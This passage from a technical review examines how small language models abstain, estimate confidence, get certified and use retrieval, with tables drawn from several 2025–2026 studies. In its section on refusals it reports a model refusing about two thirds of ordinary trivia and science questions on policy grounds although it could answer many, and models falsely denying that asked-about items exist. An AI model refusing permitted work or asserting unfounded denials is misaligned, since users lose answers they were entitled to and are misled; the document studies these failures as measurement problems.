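The conclusion would be wrong if a trained model had clearly higher correct abstention than every other configuration at the same attempt rate. For someone building a small model, the more useful test is whether the trained model beats a confidence threshold applied to the same model before training. The tester would vary the threshold, using the same prompt, and plot correct abstention against the attempt rate. A trained model above that curve would have gained something a threshold can't provide. Abstain-R1 might pass this test. None of the three was trained for quite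 this task, since Trust-Align learned to answer only from documents and Abstain-R1 learned without them. A model trained for it might also do better.

### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

How well a model abstains depends on the confidence estimate it uses to decide whether to answer. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. They tested ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model predicted the probability it would give to the right option.

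Before training, the models' written predictions of their accuracy correlated at only 0.04 with their actual accuracy. After training, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.73 on categories of question left out of training. Some of the improvement may come from using a probe instead of written numbers.

Yax and colleagues compared its predictions with the model's accuracy and with its consistency, which they define as

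consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities. If a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. Consistency therefore can't be used to detect errors that the model makes confidently.

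On medical questions from new specialties, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The predictions were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. They also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a blind guess, although the model did worse than that on many questions. In arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

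Models trained on arithmetic made predictions that tracked accuracy on other arithmetic problems but tracked consistency on science or medicine questions. The training hadn't taught them a general ability to predict their accuracy. Across all the data, predictions followed consistency more closely as questions became less similar to the training questions. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns how well it does on familiar kinds of question, much as an outside observer could, and relies on how settled its answer is when the question is unfamiliar.

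If a distilled student wrongly gives "12 June" as Ayrton's birthday every time, sampling eight answers won't expose the mistake, and confidence training on other subjects probably won't either. Abstention training may therefore remove many of a student's guesses but not its confident errors. This is a particular concern after distillation with reverse KL, which can concentrate a student's probabilities more than its knowledge justifies.

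Some confident errors may still be detectable, since the probe in *Inside-Out* sometimes ranked a correct answer first even though the model never gave it, which consistency can't explain. But the probe had trained on the same kinds of question, so it may have had the same advantage as the arithmetic models. The difference on science and medicine was also a matter of degree, since the trained predictions still contained useful information about accuracy in those subjects.

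A tester can measure the problem directly by sampling eight answers per question, picking out the questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer at least seven times, and counting how often it abstains on them when allowed to. The test questions should cover subjects that were not in the abstention training, because familiar subjects will make the result look too good.

### Recalibration doesn't improve ranking

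Developers often try to fix overconfidence by recalibrating, which means converting each stated confidence into a more realistic one. Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that this can't make a model better at choosing what to answer if the conversion keeps the model's answers in the same order of confidence.

Suppose the conversion turns 95% into 70% and 90% into 60%. A model that answers only when its confidence is at least 90% on the old scale will give the same answers with a threshold of 60% on the new one. Every threshold on one scale has a matching threshold on the other, so the possible combinations of coverage and selective risk are the same. The AUROC is also the same because it depends only on the order of the answers.

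The proof covers a single conversion applied to every question. If a developer recalibrates each subject separately, questions from different subjects can change places in the ranking. Some conversions also merge several confidence levels into one. In Shen's experiments, a common method called isotonic regression reduced about 20 levels to 5 on average, which left fewer thresholds to choose from.

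Shen tested eleven models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions. Each model wrote its choice and a confidence from 0 to 100. The median confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy came closer to this high confidence, not because they expressed more doubt.

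One standard correction, temperature scaling, can't repair such a model at all if its accuracy is below 50%. It converts a confidence c into

σ(ln(c / (1 − c)) / T)

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and T is a positive number chosen to fit the data. If c is above 50%, the logarithm is positive, so the result stays above 50% for every T. Qwen2.5-0.5B got 22.4% right on TruthfulQA, so its calibration error had to stay above 27.6 points, and the best temperature left 28.3. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant inside σ, can move confidence below 50%. The table shows what it achieved.

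| | Accuracy | Calibration error, before → after Platt scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 → 0.060 | 0.477 |
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC-Challenge | 25.5% | 0.687 → 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARC-Challenge | 89.2% | 0.068 → 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 91.8% | 0.023 → 0.033 | 0.655 |

Platt scaling made Gemma 3 1B almost perfectly calibrated, but with an AUROC of 0.516, its confidence still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Even the accurate 12B model did no better. Adjusting the stated confidence scores won't help, so a developer with results like these needs a different signal, such as a probe or the model's output probabilities.

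### A guarantee from 200 questions

Even a model with a good signal can pass a small test by luck. Shen therefore uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard method for finding how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If a model gives n answers and k are wrong, the 95% upper bound is the error rate u for which

Σ C(n, i) · uⁱ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate is u.

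Suppose a model answers 60 of 200 test questions and gets 6 wrong. The observed error rate is 10%, but a higher true rate could easily produce the same result.

| True error rate | Probability of 6 or fewer errors in 60 answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 15% | 18% |
| 18.8% | 5% |
| 20% | 3% |

The upper bound is therefore 18.8%. If the developer fixed the confidence threshold before the test, the model meets a 20% error limit. If the developer tried 20 thresholds and kept the best, one of them may have looked good by chance. Shen corrects for this by dividing the permitted 5% by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, the probability on the right side of the equation becomes 0.25%, the bound rises to about 25%, and the model no longer meets the limit.

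Shen applied this procedure to all 22 combinations of a model and a test, with 200 questions for each certificate. Only three qualified at a 20% limit:

| | Coverage on new questions | Selective risk | Error rate if it answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |

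Both ARC-Challenge results depend mainly on accuracy, since these models would have met the limit without abstaining. Abstention brought a model's error rate below 20% only on TruthfulQA. A certificate shows that a system's error rate is acceptable, which is often what a developer wants to know, but it doesn't show that the model has good boundary awareness.

No combination qualified at a 10% limit, partly because 200 questions are too few. With 20 possible thresholds, a model that answered all 200 could make at most 8 errors (4%) and still qualify. With 1,000 questions, it could make about 73 (about 7%). A small model that must answer selectively needs even more questions, because only those it answers count towards the bound.

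The guarantee also depends on users asking the same mix of questions as in the test. When Shen reused thresholds from ARC-Challenge on TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 points. A guarantee for one subject or language therefore doesn't carry over to another.

### Refusals, denials and invented questions

These calculations require someone to decide which replies count as abstentions. In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to label each reply as an answer, an admission of ignorance or a refusal on policy grounds. Of the 1,080 test questions, 867 had answers. The other 213 were about invented people and things or left out necessary information.

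Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 725 questions (67.13%) on policy grounds, although they were ordinary questions on subjects such as trivia and science. It admitted ignorance on another 207 and answered 148, 71 of them correctly. When Meng and colleagues asked it for only a short answer, its overall score rose from 15.7% to 23.4%, so it had been withholding answers it could give. Counting the original refusals as abstentions would misleadingly suggest a very cautious model that declined 86% of questions.

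A model can also deny that the thing in the question exists. When Thakur and colleagues asked about copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B replied that it wasn't a recognized item and would therefore provide 0 armour points. The model treated its own lack of knowledge as a fact about the game. Without retrieved passages, models gave such denials in 32.4% of their replies to the unanswerable questions. Counting these as abstentions would reward claims that are false or, at best, unfounded.

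The wording of the prompt can change the results as much as training does. In *Know2Guess*, a more compact prompt raised Llama-3-8B's abstention on unanswerable questions from 11.3% to 72.8%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 41.4% to 37.5%. A tester who gave the trained model a better prompt than the original model would mistake the prompt's effect for an effect of training.

Another problem is that a model may recognize invented questions by their style. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize their unanswerable questions from words and letter patterns alone, and it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on new questions. It had no access to any model's knowledge, but it could use words such as "observatory" and "festival", which were more common in the invented questions. Qwen3-8B abstained on all 213 unanswerable questions, but it may have recognized their style rather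 than the limits of its own knowledge. It also abstained needlessly on 36% of the answerable ones.

Thakur and colleagues reduced this problem by generating both kinds of question in the same way. A similar classifier scored 0.80 with names left in the game and 0.57 after they removed them. For a distilled student, real facts are a better test than invented ones, because a question about an invented composer can't show whether the student knows it has forgotten Ayrton's birthday. The tester can pair a fact the student reliably recalls with one it has forgotten, ideally about the same person, and ask about both in the same style.

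Answerable questions need checking too. In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the right option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%. With the options shuffled, the same strategy scored 24.8%.

### Size and leaderboards

Size is a poor predictor of how well a model will do on these tests. In *Know2Guess*, Qwen3.5-9B made the right decision on 57.0% of questions and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2 on 54.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The smallest of three FLAN-T5 models, with 0.25 billion parameters, scored higher than the largest. Models from different families differ in training as well as size, so comparisons within a family are more informative. The next table gives results from Thakur and colleagues, with five retrieved passages and thinking off.

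| | Correct abstention | Attempt rate | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 92.1% | 53.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.3% | 98.4% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.7% | 97.3% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 52.3% | 99.0% | 66.2% |

The larger Gemma was better on every measure. The larger Qwen was more accurate but hardly better at abstaining, and with thinking on, correct abstention was 62.9% for the 4B model and 52.0% for the 32B model. Across 20 open models, accuracy rose with size, but correct abstention had no statistically significant relation to size. Twenty models are too few to rule out a modest effect.

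Leaderboards can make a small model look better or worse than it is, depending on which score they use. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a widely used benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by all replies that weren't correct, including abstentions. In December 2026, LFM3-1.7B had one of the lowest rates of any model, at 8%.

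That is far better than the model with the benchmark's highest net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. That model, Claude Fable 5.2, got 79% right and had a net score of 67, so it got about 12% wrong. Dividing 12 by the 21% of replies that weren't correct gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. But only about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong.

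The small model's 8% hallucination rate doesn't measure how reliable its answers are. At that rate, if it got 5% of questions right, it would get 7.6% wrong and abstain on the rest, so about 60% of its answers would be wrong. Its right answers would outnumber its wrong ones only if it got more than 7.4% of questions right. A model that never answered would have a hallucination rate of zero. A tester should therefore also look up accuracy and use the two figures to calculate coverage and selective risk.

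### A checklist for testers

- Map the final model's knowledge at the precision users will run, and test it on real facts it has kept and lost.
- Include subjects that were absent from abstention training, and test each language separately.
- Give the original and trained models the same prompts, thinking setting and room to answer.
- Count right answers, wrong answers, admissions of ignorance, policy refusals and denials separately.
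- Compare selective risk at equal coverage, with random abstention and a confidence threshold on the original model as baselines.
- Check both models' accuracy on the questions the trained model attempts, in case training has damaged its answers.
- Report how often the model abstains on errors that it repeats consistently.
- Fix the threshold before the final test, then report the upper bound on the error rate as well as the observed rate.

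## Replacing stored facts with retrieval

A model that recognizes a gap in its knowledge can look the answer up instead of abstaining. Some people would go further and leave most facts out of small models. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calls such a model a "cognitive core". In a June 2025 post quoted in *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits*, he described it as a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". *A Technique of Pure Reason* had proposed much the same design a few weeks earlier, in which the model does the reasoning and tools supply the rest.

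In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy said the core might need only a billion parameters, and that developers would probably distil it from a much better model. It might have to look up the answer to a factual question, but "it knows that it doesn't know". He would keep some basic knowledge in the model, because a model that looked up everything couldn't think in its head. He also expects a model with less memory to reason better, since it would have to find general patterns instead of reciting text.

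Karpathy's forecast covers the next 20 years. It assumes that a small model can use the text it finds and can tell when to search. Researchers have tested both abilities in today's models.

### How retrieval works

A basic retrieval system has four steps:

1. Before any question arrives, a program splits a collection of documents into passages, often of about 100 words, and builds an index of them.
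2. When a user asks a question, a search program scores the passages. Keyword methods such as BM25 look for the question's words and give rare words more weight. Dense retrieval uses a second model to turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.
3. The system puts the best few passages into the prompt along with the question.
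4. The language model reads the prompt and writes an answer.

Before the second step, some systems add a trigger that decides whether to search. For the question about Hertha Ayrton's birthday, the search might return a passage that gives the date. It might also return one about her husband, the physicist William Ayrton, who had a different birthday.

### Whether small models use what they find

Pandey tested how well models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters use retrieved text. Half of the 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The four smaller models first answered without documents. Pandey counted a question as known to a model if the model's answer exactly matched a reference answer, and as unknown otherwise. Pandey then gave the models passages from a dense retriever, and in another run put a passage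 containing the answer first. The table shows how many questions three of the models answered correctly.

| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown questions, dense retrieval | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unknown questions, passage containing the answer | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Known questions, dense retrieval | 36.0% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| Known questions, passage containing the answer | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |

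Even with the answer in the prompt, the 7B model got only 14.6% of its unknown questions right. Adding passages also turned 42–64% of the right answers into wrong ones. The 360M model got every question wrong once it had passages, although only 11 of its questions were known to begin with.

Pandey concludes that models this small fail mainly at using the retrieved text, and that better search would help them little. The study's design allows other explanations. A passage counted as containing the answer if the answer's words appeared anywhere in it, even if the passage was about something else. For a question about which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, a passage about a Danish football club would count if it mentioned Denmark. The collection covered about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet it had a matching passage for 75.6% of the questions.

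The dense retriever's results suggest that many of these passages were irrelevant. Averaged over the two question sets, it put a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for about 34% of questions. (Pandey's overall figure of 22.9% also includes a third set, on which the retriever found nothing.) So for more than half of the questions with a qualifying passage, the retriever ranked none of them among the 20 most relevant. Many of those passages probably mentioned the answer only in passing, so no reader could have used them to answer the question.

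The standard prompt also told the models to answer based on the provided context, so a model following it should decline when the passage doesn't support an answer. Refusals made up 24% of the 7B model's failures, and some of them may have been correct. But the instruction can't fully explain why accuracy fell with retrieval. Pandey tried three prompts on the 3B model with 200 questions and dense retrieval. The model got 12.0% right with the standard prompt, 12.5% when told to use the context only if it helped, and 9.0% with no instruction about the context. Without retrieval, it got 19.5% right.

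Exact-match grading makes the results look worse than they are. It marks "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" as wrong because the reference answer is just "Canberra". With looser grading, the 7B model's 14.6% rises to about 21%. Strict grading probably also exaggerates the damage to known answers. A question counted as known only if the model had answered it in exactly the right form, and the model tends to give longer replies that begin "According to the context" when it is given passages.

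Some of the known answers must also have been lucky, and any change to the prompt might have altered them. To find out how many, Pandey would have needed to replace the passages with harmless filler text. This problem doesn't affect the fall in overall accuracy, which is measured across all the answers before and after retrieval. The 4-bit storage that Pandey used for most models isn't the only cause of the fall, because Llama-3.1-8B ran at 16 bits and its accuracy on 200 questions still fell from 24.0% to between 16.5% and 17.5%, depending on the search method.

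### Better results with better conditions

Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, got very different results with SmolLM2-360M, a version of Pandey's smallest model without the instruction training. They used BM25 to fetch four passages per question from all of English Wikipedia. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 52.2% on TriviaQA and from 1.4% to 17.9% on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. Their grading was more generous, since on TriviaQA they accepted an answer that appeared anywhere in the first 100 characters. They also ended the prompt with "answer is", which suits a model that completes text. Even so, the model could not have doubled its TriviaQA score without using the passages.

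Training can also help. In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B with a search engine that covers Wikipedia. The model got 4.3% of Natural Questions right by exact match when it was only prompted to search, and 44.4% after reinforcement learning with Search-R1. The first score is lower than a 7B model usually gets from memory, so part of the gain probably came from learning to use the search tool and format an answer. But the final score shows that a 7B model can do well under the same strict grading that Pandey used.

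Retrieval has had mixed results on scientific questions. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (Kelber, Jobst and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on 108 questions that require drawing on several papers. Other language models scored the answers from 1 to 5 for organization, coverage and relevance. With retrieval, the average score fell from 4.19 to 3.72 for the 3B model and from 4.32 to 4.04 for the 8B model. But without retrieval, neither model produced any correct citations. The scores measure how good an answer looks, so a fluent answer with invented details could score well. A reader who needs to check the claims might prefer the answer with citations.

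Kelber and colleagues also used PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with answers such as "yes" and "no". Their document collection was mostly computer science and physics papers, so this in effect tested how models cope with irrelevant passages.

| | Without passages | With retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.4% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.8% | 45.9% |
| Fully fine-tuned version | 60.6% | 58.0% |

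The irrelevant passages lowered the original models' scores by 15 and 19 points. Fine-tuning on scholarly tasks reduced the loss to less than 3 points, although the fine-tuned model did slightly worse without passages. When Kelber and colleagues supplied the relevant abstract, the 8B model got 75.6% right and the 3B model 62.4%. Judging by the scores, this last test seems to have used different questions, so its results are only roughly comparable. They still fit the paper's conclusion that retrieval and model size are "complementary rather than interchangeable".

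Pandey's results are therefore better evidence of a poor setup than of a limit on small models. Adding a search tool to a small model that hasn't been trained to use one may well make it less accurate if the document collection rarely covers the questions.

### What boundary awareness is worth

Pandey's figures can also show how much a model would gain from knowing when to search under such conditions. Of every 100 questions, the 7B model knows 18.5 and doesn't know 81.5. Dense retrieval gives it the right answer to 8.0% of the unknown questions and takes away 51.2% of its right answers to the known ones. If it retrieves for every question, the change in the number of right answers is

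81.5 × 0.080 − 18.5 × 0.512 = 6.52 − 9.47 = −2.95

If it retrieved only for the unknown questions, it would gain about 6.5 right answers and lose none.

A real trigger makes mistakes in both directions. Let h be the share of unknown questions that it sends to search, and f the share of known questions that it sends. The change is then

6.52h − 9.47f

The trigger increases the number of right answers when f, the share of known questions it sends to search, is less than about 0.69 times h, the share of unknown questions it sends. A trigger that sends 80% of unknown questions to search must therefore send fewer than 55% of known ones. If the trigger is equally accurate on both kinds of question, it breaks even at 59% accuracy. At 80% accuracy, it gains 3.3 right answers per 100 questions.

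A developer can also check the questions that the trigger sends to search. If G is the gain on each unknown question and L is the loss on each known one, the share of these questions that are unknown must exceed

L / (G + L) = 51.2 / (8.0 + 51.2) = 86.5%

Picking questions at random would give 81.5%, so the trigger needs to do only a little better than chance to break even. Getting most of the possible gain is much harder. The table shows the gain over never searching, assuming that a trigger's confidence scores for known and unknown questions follow two bell curves of equal width and that the developer picks the best threshold.

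| AUROC of the trigger | Questions sent to search | Extra right answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 31% | 0.6 |
| 0.72 | 43% | 1.3 |
| 0.80 | 53% | 2.3 |
| 0.90 | 64% | 3.7 |
| 1.00 | 81.5% | 6.5 |

These gains are probably too high, because some answers changed between right and wrong by chance and no trigger can predict that.

For a model that makes such poor use of passages, abstaining is a better response to an unknown question than searching. Suppose each error loses one point, as in the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues. The model scores −63 per 100 questions if it answers everything from memory. If it searches exactly when it doesn't know the answer, it gets 25 right and 75 wrong, for a score of −50. If it abstains on those questions instead, it scores 18.5.

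The trigger matters less to accuracy when retrieval works well. SmolLM2-360M gained 26.8 points on TriviaQA by retrieving for every question. Even if the passages caused it to miss a fifth of the questions it would otherwise have got right, a perfect trigger would add only about 5 points more. At that rate, the same formula shows that retrieving for every question would improve accuracy as long as the model didn't know the answers to at least 32% of them, and it didn't know about 75%. A developer should measure the gains and losses from retrieval on their own system before putting much effort into a trigger.

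### Choosing a trigger

Popularity was an early trigger for retrieval. In 2022, Mallen and colleagues studied how the benefit of retrieval varies with how well known a question's subject is, and proposed searching only when the subject is obscure. This needs no access to the model, and it works to the extent that models know more about popular subjects. But popularity doesn't show which facts about a well-known person a student has lost. It was only a weak guide in the maps made by Aijaz and colleagues, though nearly all of those questions were about obscure subjects. It should do better on questions ranging from capitals to minor officials.

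Another approach is to let the model draft an answer and search only if its confidence in the draft is low. The developer can measure confidence with P(True), agreement among several drafts, or the probability of the answer. But search is often quick. In Pandey's tests, BM25 took 3.5 milliseconds per question and dense retrieval about 230. Sampling eight answers would take longer than a 3.5-millisecond search, so the main reason to do it would be to protect right answers from distracting passages. Avoiding searches matters more if they run over a slow connection or cost money.

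In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen and colleagues estimate a model's confidence before it writes anything. They ask the model whether it can answer the question accurately and measure the probability it gives to "Yes". Their full method, Internal Confidence, computes this probability at every layer and at the last few tokens of the prompt, then takes a weighted average. The weights are proportional to exp(−d²), where d is the distance from the last layer or the last token, so the average depends mostly on values near the model's final output.

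On TriviaQA, the AUROC of Internal Confidence rose with model size, from 0.647 for Phi-3-mini to 0.687 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.719 for Qwen2.5-14B. The three models come from different families, so size may not be the cause. On science questions, the scores were 0.607, 0.581 and 0.626, with no steady rise. The averaging in Internal Confidence didn't help Phi-3-mini, the smallest model, whose plain "Yes" probability did just as well.

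The method's main advantage is speed. On maths problems with the 14B model, it took 0.3 seconds per question, while methods that judge a written answer took between 10 and 181 seconds. Its AUROC of 0.668 was close to theirs, although one of the slower methods reached 0.685. The method would save much less time on questions with short factual answers than on maths problems with long solutions.

Chen and colleagues used the score to decide when Phi-3-mini should read web search results for TriviaQA questions. At some thresholds, the model searched less often and was as accurate as when it always searched. For a system like Pandey's, however, a score with an AUROC of 0.65 would add less than one right answer per 100 questions. A probe on the activations would add several times as many if it kept the AUROC of about 0.9 that some probes have reached on small models.

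### Training a model to decide when to search

Reinforcement learning can train a model to decide for itself when to search. IKEA, a 2025 method, prompts the model to try its own knowledge first and rewards correct answers that use fewer searches. According to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), IKEA's training data is balanced between questions the model can answer from memory and questions that require a search. Without this balance, a model could do well by always searching or never searching.

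*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) gives the reward. If the model makes n searches and the maximum is N, it earns

- r₊ · (1 − n/N) for a right answer
- 0 for a wrong answer without any search
- r₋ for a wrong answer after at least one search

This sets a threshold for searching, much as the reward for "I don't know" sets one for abstaining. Suppose r₊ is 1, r₋ is 0, and the model can search at most four times. If one search leads to a right answer 80% of the time, searching once earns an average reward of 0.8 × (1 − 1/4) = 0.6. The model should then answer from memory only if it is more than 60% likely to be right. If search works only 40% of the time, the threshold falls to 30%. A model trained with a good search engine will therefore search too often if the developer later connects it to a worse one.

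IKEA's reward gives the model no reason to abstain. Searching and then guessing never earns less than admitting ignorance, unless r₋ is negative.

Training a model to search can also harm its boundary awareness. Chen, Zong and colleagues found that models made more and more unnecessary searches as training went on, including for questions they had earlier answered correctly without searching. Some of those answers then became wrong because the search results misled the model. Their remedy, AKBE, has the model attempt each training question both with and without search, then compares the results:

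- If only the attempts with search succeed, the model trains on the successful attempt that used the fewest searches.
- If attempts without search succeed, it trains on one of those, whether or not search also works.
- If everything fails, AKBE adds nothing to the ordinary training.

The table compares AKBE with Search-R1 and with OTC-PO, whose reward penalizes extra searches. It gives accuracy and the average number of searches per question for Qwen3-4B.

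| | Questions needing several facts | Questions needing one fact |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 45.4%, 3.16 searches | 55.0%, 1.41 searches |
| OTC-PO | 41.3%, 2.06 searches | 54.9%, 1.02 searches |
| AKBE | 46.8%, 2.60 searches | 55.9%, 1.16 searches |

AKBE made fewer searches than Search-R1 without losing accuracy, while the general penalty lowered accuracy by 4 points on the harder questions. But an average of 1.16 searches doesn't suggest that the model answered many single-fact questions from memory. OTC-PO's average of 1.02 is consistent with the model searching almost exactly once each time. These methods may have taught the model to stop searching sooner more than to recognize what it knows.

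AKBE also has a generous definition of what a model knows, since one correct attempt without search is enough. If the model has a 20% chance of being right and makes five attempts, there is a 67% chance that at least one will be correct. Training would then push the model to answer the question from memory, even though it usually gets it wrong. A developer could instead require most attempts to be correct, as in the maps described earlier.

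The comparison between attempts with and without search has to use the current model. *SAAS* (2026), which also makes this comparison, points out that reinforcement learning changes which questions a model can answer unaided and how many searches it needs for the rest. Performance dropped when the researchers stopped updating the boundary from the current model. R1-Searcher++ deliberately moves the boundary by training the model to remember facts it has retrieved. This reduces future searches but works against the idea of keeping facts out of a small model, which may have little room for them.

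### Models that keep their facts outside

The methods so far start with a model that has already memorized a patchy set of facts. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, instead try to keep specific facts out of the parameters. Another language model goes through the training text and marks facts such as Napoleon's birthplace as database lookups. These facts stay in the text during pretraining, but the new model isn't trained to predict them. It learns to write the lookup, which names a subject and a relation. When the finished model writes a lookup, a program finds the closest match among 54.6 million stored facts and inserts it into the text.

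Their model with 382 million parameters wrote short biographies in which a reference source supported 31.9% of the facts. A model of the same size with ordinary training scored 14.0%, and Llama2-7B, with about 18 times as many parameters, scored 34.0%.

Feldman and colleagues removed the written query. When their model, Co-LMLM, produces a marker for a fact, the system searches the store using the model's activations at that point. The next table compares versions with 360 million parameters trained on the same general web text and Wikipedia data.

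| | TriviaQA | PopQA, obscure subjects | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6% | 18.9% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary model with retrieved passages | 42.5% | 33.9% | 15.3% |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9% | 50.6% | 21.7% |
| Co-LMLM without its store | 9.2% | 17.3% | 0.5% |
| Co-LMLM with its store and passages | 48.8% | 51.8% | 27.8% |

Co-LMLM did better than ordinary retrieval on obscure subjects and SimpleQA, but worse on TriviaQA. Without its database, it had less factual knowledge than the ordinary model, as its designers intended. Feldman and colleagues note that its SimpleQA score is higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. That is weak evidence about the models' relative abilities, because SimpleQA is meant to test knowledge stored in the model itself and only Co-LMLM had a database.

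This design could greatly reduce the memory needed for boundary awareness, because Co-LMLM doesn't have to track which facts it has stored. It can follow the rule of looking up specific names, dates and numbers and relying on its parameters for everything else.

It still doesn't follow the rule perfectly. When Feldman and colleagues forced a lookup before every answer, accuracy rose from 36.9% to 43.3% on TriviaQA and from 21.7% to 27.6% on SimpleQA. On the 1,399 PopQA questions, forcing a lookup corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 2.7 points. Choosing the better of the two modes for each question would have gained 7.2 points, so even a model built for lookups would benefit from a better way of deciding when to use them.

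Co-LMLM rarely failed to use a correct answer it had retrieved. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, it got 45 wrong. The lookup returned the wrong information in 32 of these cases, the model never looked up the right thing in 12, and it had the answer but failed to use it in only one. Each lookup returns a short phrase, which is easier to use than several 100-word passages. A developer of a small model might get some of the same benefit by using a separate program to cut retrieved passages down to the relevant sentence.

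The store also takes up space. The version built from Wikipedia has about 240 million entries. One of the paper's compression settings appears to use 240 bytes per search key, so the keys alone would take up about 58 gigabytes, compared with less than 1 gigabyte for the model at 16 bits. A phone would probably have to query a server, and would need a fallback when it had no connection.

### Judging what the search returns

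If the store has no close match for a lookup, Co-LMLM goes back to generating text without retrieval. It may then produce a fact stored in its weights, or guess. A developer could make it abstain at that point, since a failed lookup is direct evidence that the fact is missing from the store. But a close match can also be wrong. When asked who wrote *Rage*, Co-LMLM retrieved Bob Woodward, who wrote a book with that title, but the question was about Jonathan Kellerman's book.

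Retrieval therefore changes the question a model has to ask itself. Besides judging whether it remembers a fact, it has to judge whether the text in front of it supplies that fact. Feng, Jiang and colleagues, in *Trust Within?*, combine the two judgements and reward different behaviour in each of the four resulting cases. For Ayrton's birthday, the right behaviour might look like this:

| | The passage gives her birthday | The passage gives only her husband's |
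|---|---|---|
| The model remembers the date | Answer, and check that the two agree | Answer from memory |
| The model doesn't remember it | Answer from the passage | Search again or abstain |

The bottom right case is the most dangerous for a small model. The passage contains the right surname and a full date, so an answer copied from it would look well supported. Pandey's 3B model made this kind of error by naming Liam Neeson, who starred in *Schindler's List*, as the film's director. In the top right case, the model has to answer from memory instead of the text, and Pandey's models often failed to do so.

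Search agents, which decide what to look up and when to stop, also need to learn to abstain. *BAPO* (2026) rewards an agent for saying "I don't know" only when its reasoning has reached its limit. It suspends that reward early in training so that the agent doesn't learn to give up as a shortcut. KARL's two-stage training addresses the same danger in models without search. Models with retrieval still need training to abstain. In DECLINECRAFT, they tried to answer questions that their passages didn't cover.

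A teacher can at least show a student when a passage lacks the answer, because both read the same text. But even the best student in the reading experiments by Hou and colleagues answered more than a quarter of the questions it should have declined. Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to 100 questions, and a search supplies 80 of them. If the model reads all 80 correctly but declines only 15 of the other 20 questions, it gives 5 wrong answers, each with a retrieved passage that seems to support it. Developers should therefore include test questions for which the search returns a passage about the right subject that leaves out the fact.
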